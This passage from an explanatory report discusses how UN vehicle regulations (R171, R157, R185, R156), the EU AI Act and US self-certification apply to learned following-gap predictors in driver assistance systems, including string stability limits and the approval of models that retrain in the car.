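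A gap predictor needs both measurements like SMIRK's and audits, because the measurements would show little about whether anyone had considered distracted drivers, and even a complete set of audit reports would not show that the predictor outputs a 1.0 s gap in sleet.

### UN rules for assistance and automation

In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together. It therefore applies to a learned following gap inside a Level 2 system, but not to ACC on its own. According to UNECE (2024), the UN commission responsible for these rules, the regulation is technologically neutral and leaves responsibility with the driver.

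The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguishes requirements by how an authority can check them. The authority can test the car to check what a system "shall" do, but it checks what a system "shall be designed to" do by examining the design, for example by analysing the control strategies. It can therefore question how a predictor sets the gap to the car ahead, but the distinction does not require it to inspect the inside of the trained model.

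GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in an index of UN vehicle documents, describes amendments, since adopted, that allow the system to start manoeuvres itself and to skip some requests to hold the wheel. They also cover string stability, which means that a small change in speed must not grow as it passes from car to car. This bears directly on the time gap. For the simple ACC control law used earlier, with gains k₁ and k₂ and no delays, a line of identical cars is string stable if

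k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.05 and an illustrative k₂ of 0.6 per second, T has to be at least 1.57 s, so the 1.8 and 2.2 s settings pass and the 1.0 and 1.4 s settings fail. The same limit applies when the driver sets the gap with a button, but a predictor could put thousands of cars on a short setting in the same traffic jam. The manufacturer has to tune the controller for the shortest gap the model may select, or prevent the model from selecting that gap.

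Further changes would give the system more freedom. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed new rules. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety organisation ETSC, they would let the system overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. ETSC considers this risky. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative objected that assistance might come too close to automation. The working party sent the draft to WP.29, the UN forum that votes on vehicle regulations. The Council of the EU listed changes to Regulations 157 and 171 among the proposals that WP.29 might adopt in June 2026. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would add safety management processes while cars are in use.

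Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. It sets a legal minimum for the time gap to the vehicle ahead, which rises from 1.0 s at walking pace to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must follow national rules. A learned setting of 1.0 s at 60 km/h would be illegal, even if the driver preferred it. The approval authority tests the car's behaviour and audits the manufacturer's safety processes.

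On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. Governments have six months after notification to object to a new UN regulation, so this one cannot take effect before late December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as based on a safety case and a safety management system.

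WP.29 also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries without type approval can use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal combined a safety case with simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, a motoring federation, calls the two regulations the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

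### The EU AI Act and American self-certification

A learned component whose failure endangers people can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act of 2024. But Article 2 exempts products covered by EU vehicle type-approval law from almost all the duties that normally follow. Instead, when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* counts the Act among the rules that reduce the risks of neural networks in automated driving, but for type-approved cars the requirements can do this only once the Commission puts them into vehicle law.

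In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle model before sale. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect afterwards and order a recall. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a system of Level 2 or above was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Adaptive cruise control without lane centring is only Level 1, so the manufacturer would not have to report a crash even if a learned following gap contributed to it.

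| Rules | Scope | What authorities examine |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 assistance | Behaviour in tests; design and processes through documents |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Behaviour, including the gap; processes through an audit |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Processes and safety case; behaviour in tests and in use |
| EU AI Act | Type-approved cars, indirectly | Nothing until vehicle law includes its requirements |
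| US federal rules | All new cars | Mainly behaviour, after a crash or complaint |

None of these rules sets a required accuracy for a learned model. An authority gets most of its information about the model from what the manufacturer submits, so the quality of the safety case matters even where the law does not explicitly require one.

### A model that keeps learning after approval

Approval applies to a vehicle type as the manufacturer presented it, so if a gap predictor retrains itself in each car, the model in use after a month is no longer the one in the safety case.

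The model may also learn its own errors as if they were the driver's preferences. Suppose a driver wants a 1.8 s gap, the model sets 1.4 s, and the driver corrects it on one trip in five. If the car records the gap in use as the driver's choice, 80% of the new examples show 1.4 s, and retraining reinforces the error. Learning only from button presses avoids this, but then a driver who is satisfied with the gap provides no data.

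The simplest approach is to freeze the model before approval. A frozen model can still allow some personalisation if the manufacturer approves, say, five driver profiles and each car selects one. Engineers can test all five before release. However, a driver who fits none of the profiles gets poor predictions for as long as the model stays in use.

With bounded adaptation, the model keeps learning, but only within limits that the manufacturer has verified in advance. Suppose the car stores one preferred gap for each of 12 contexts, which combine rain or dry, three speed ranges, and light or dense traffic. With four gap settings, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible models. If the six rainy contexts allow only the 1.8 and 2.2 s settings, 262,144 remain. Each of these is a selection from the same 36 pairs of context and setting, so engineers can cover them all by checking those pairs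 and the changes between settings, without examining every model.

The limits do not ensure that the predictions are correct. A permitted model can still set a 1.0 s gap on a dry road for a driver who wants 2.2 s, unless the developer also forbids gaps shorter than the driver's setting. The AI Act accepts a similar approach for other products. If a provider specifies in advance how a high-risk system may change as it learns, those changes do not require a new assessment, but this provision does not cover type-approved cars.

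The remaining option is to treat each new model as a software update. Under UN Regulation 156, authorities approve the manufacturer's process for managing updates rather than the models themselves. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an approved system and, if it does, return to the authority. This works well for a shared model that the manufacturer retrains and sends out four times a year. But if 100,000 cars each retrain monthly, they produce 1.2 million new models a year, far too many to review individually.

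It is also unclear whether retraining inside the car counts as an update. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. Overnight training changes the parameters, but the car receives no package. A cautious manufacturer would agree on the limits of adaptation with the authority at the first approval rather than rely on a favourable reading of the definition.

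The re-approval step in ISO/PAS 8800 raises the same difficulty, because only the car can check a model that it retrained overnight. If the model is a small decision tree, the car can repeat the proof of the rain rule, but not the shadow running or the driver trials. The parts of the safety case that depend on those tests remain valid after retraining only if the developer tested the training procedure across many drivers before release.
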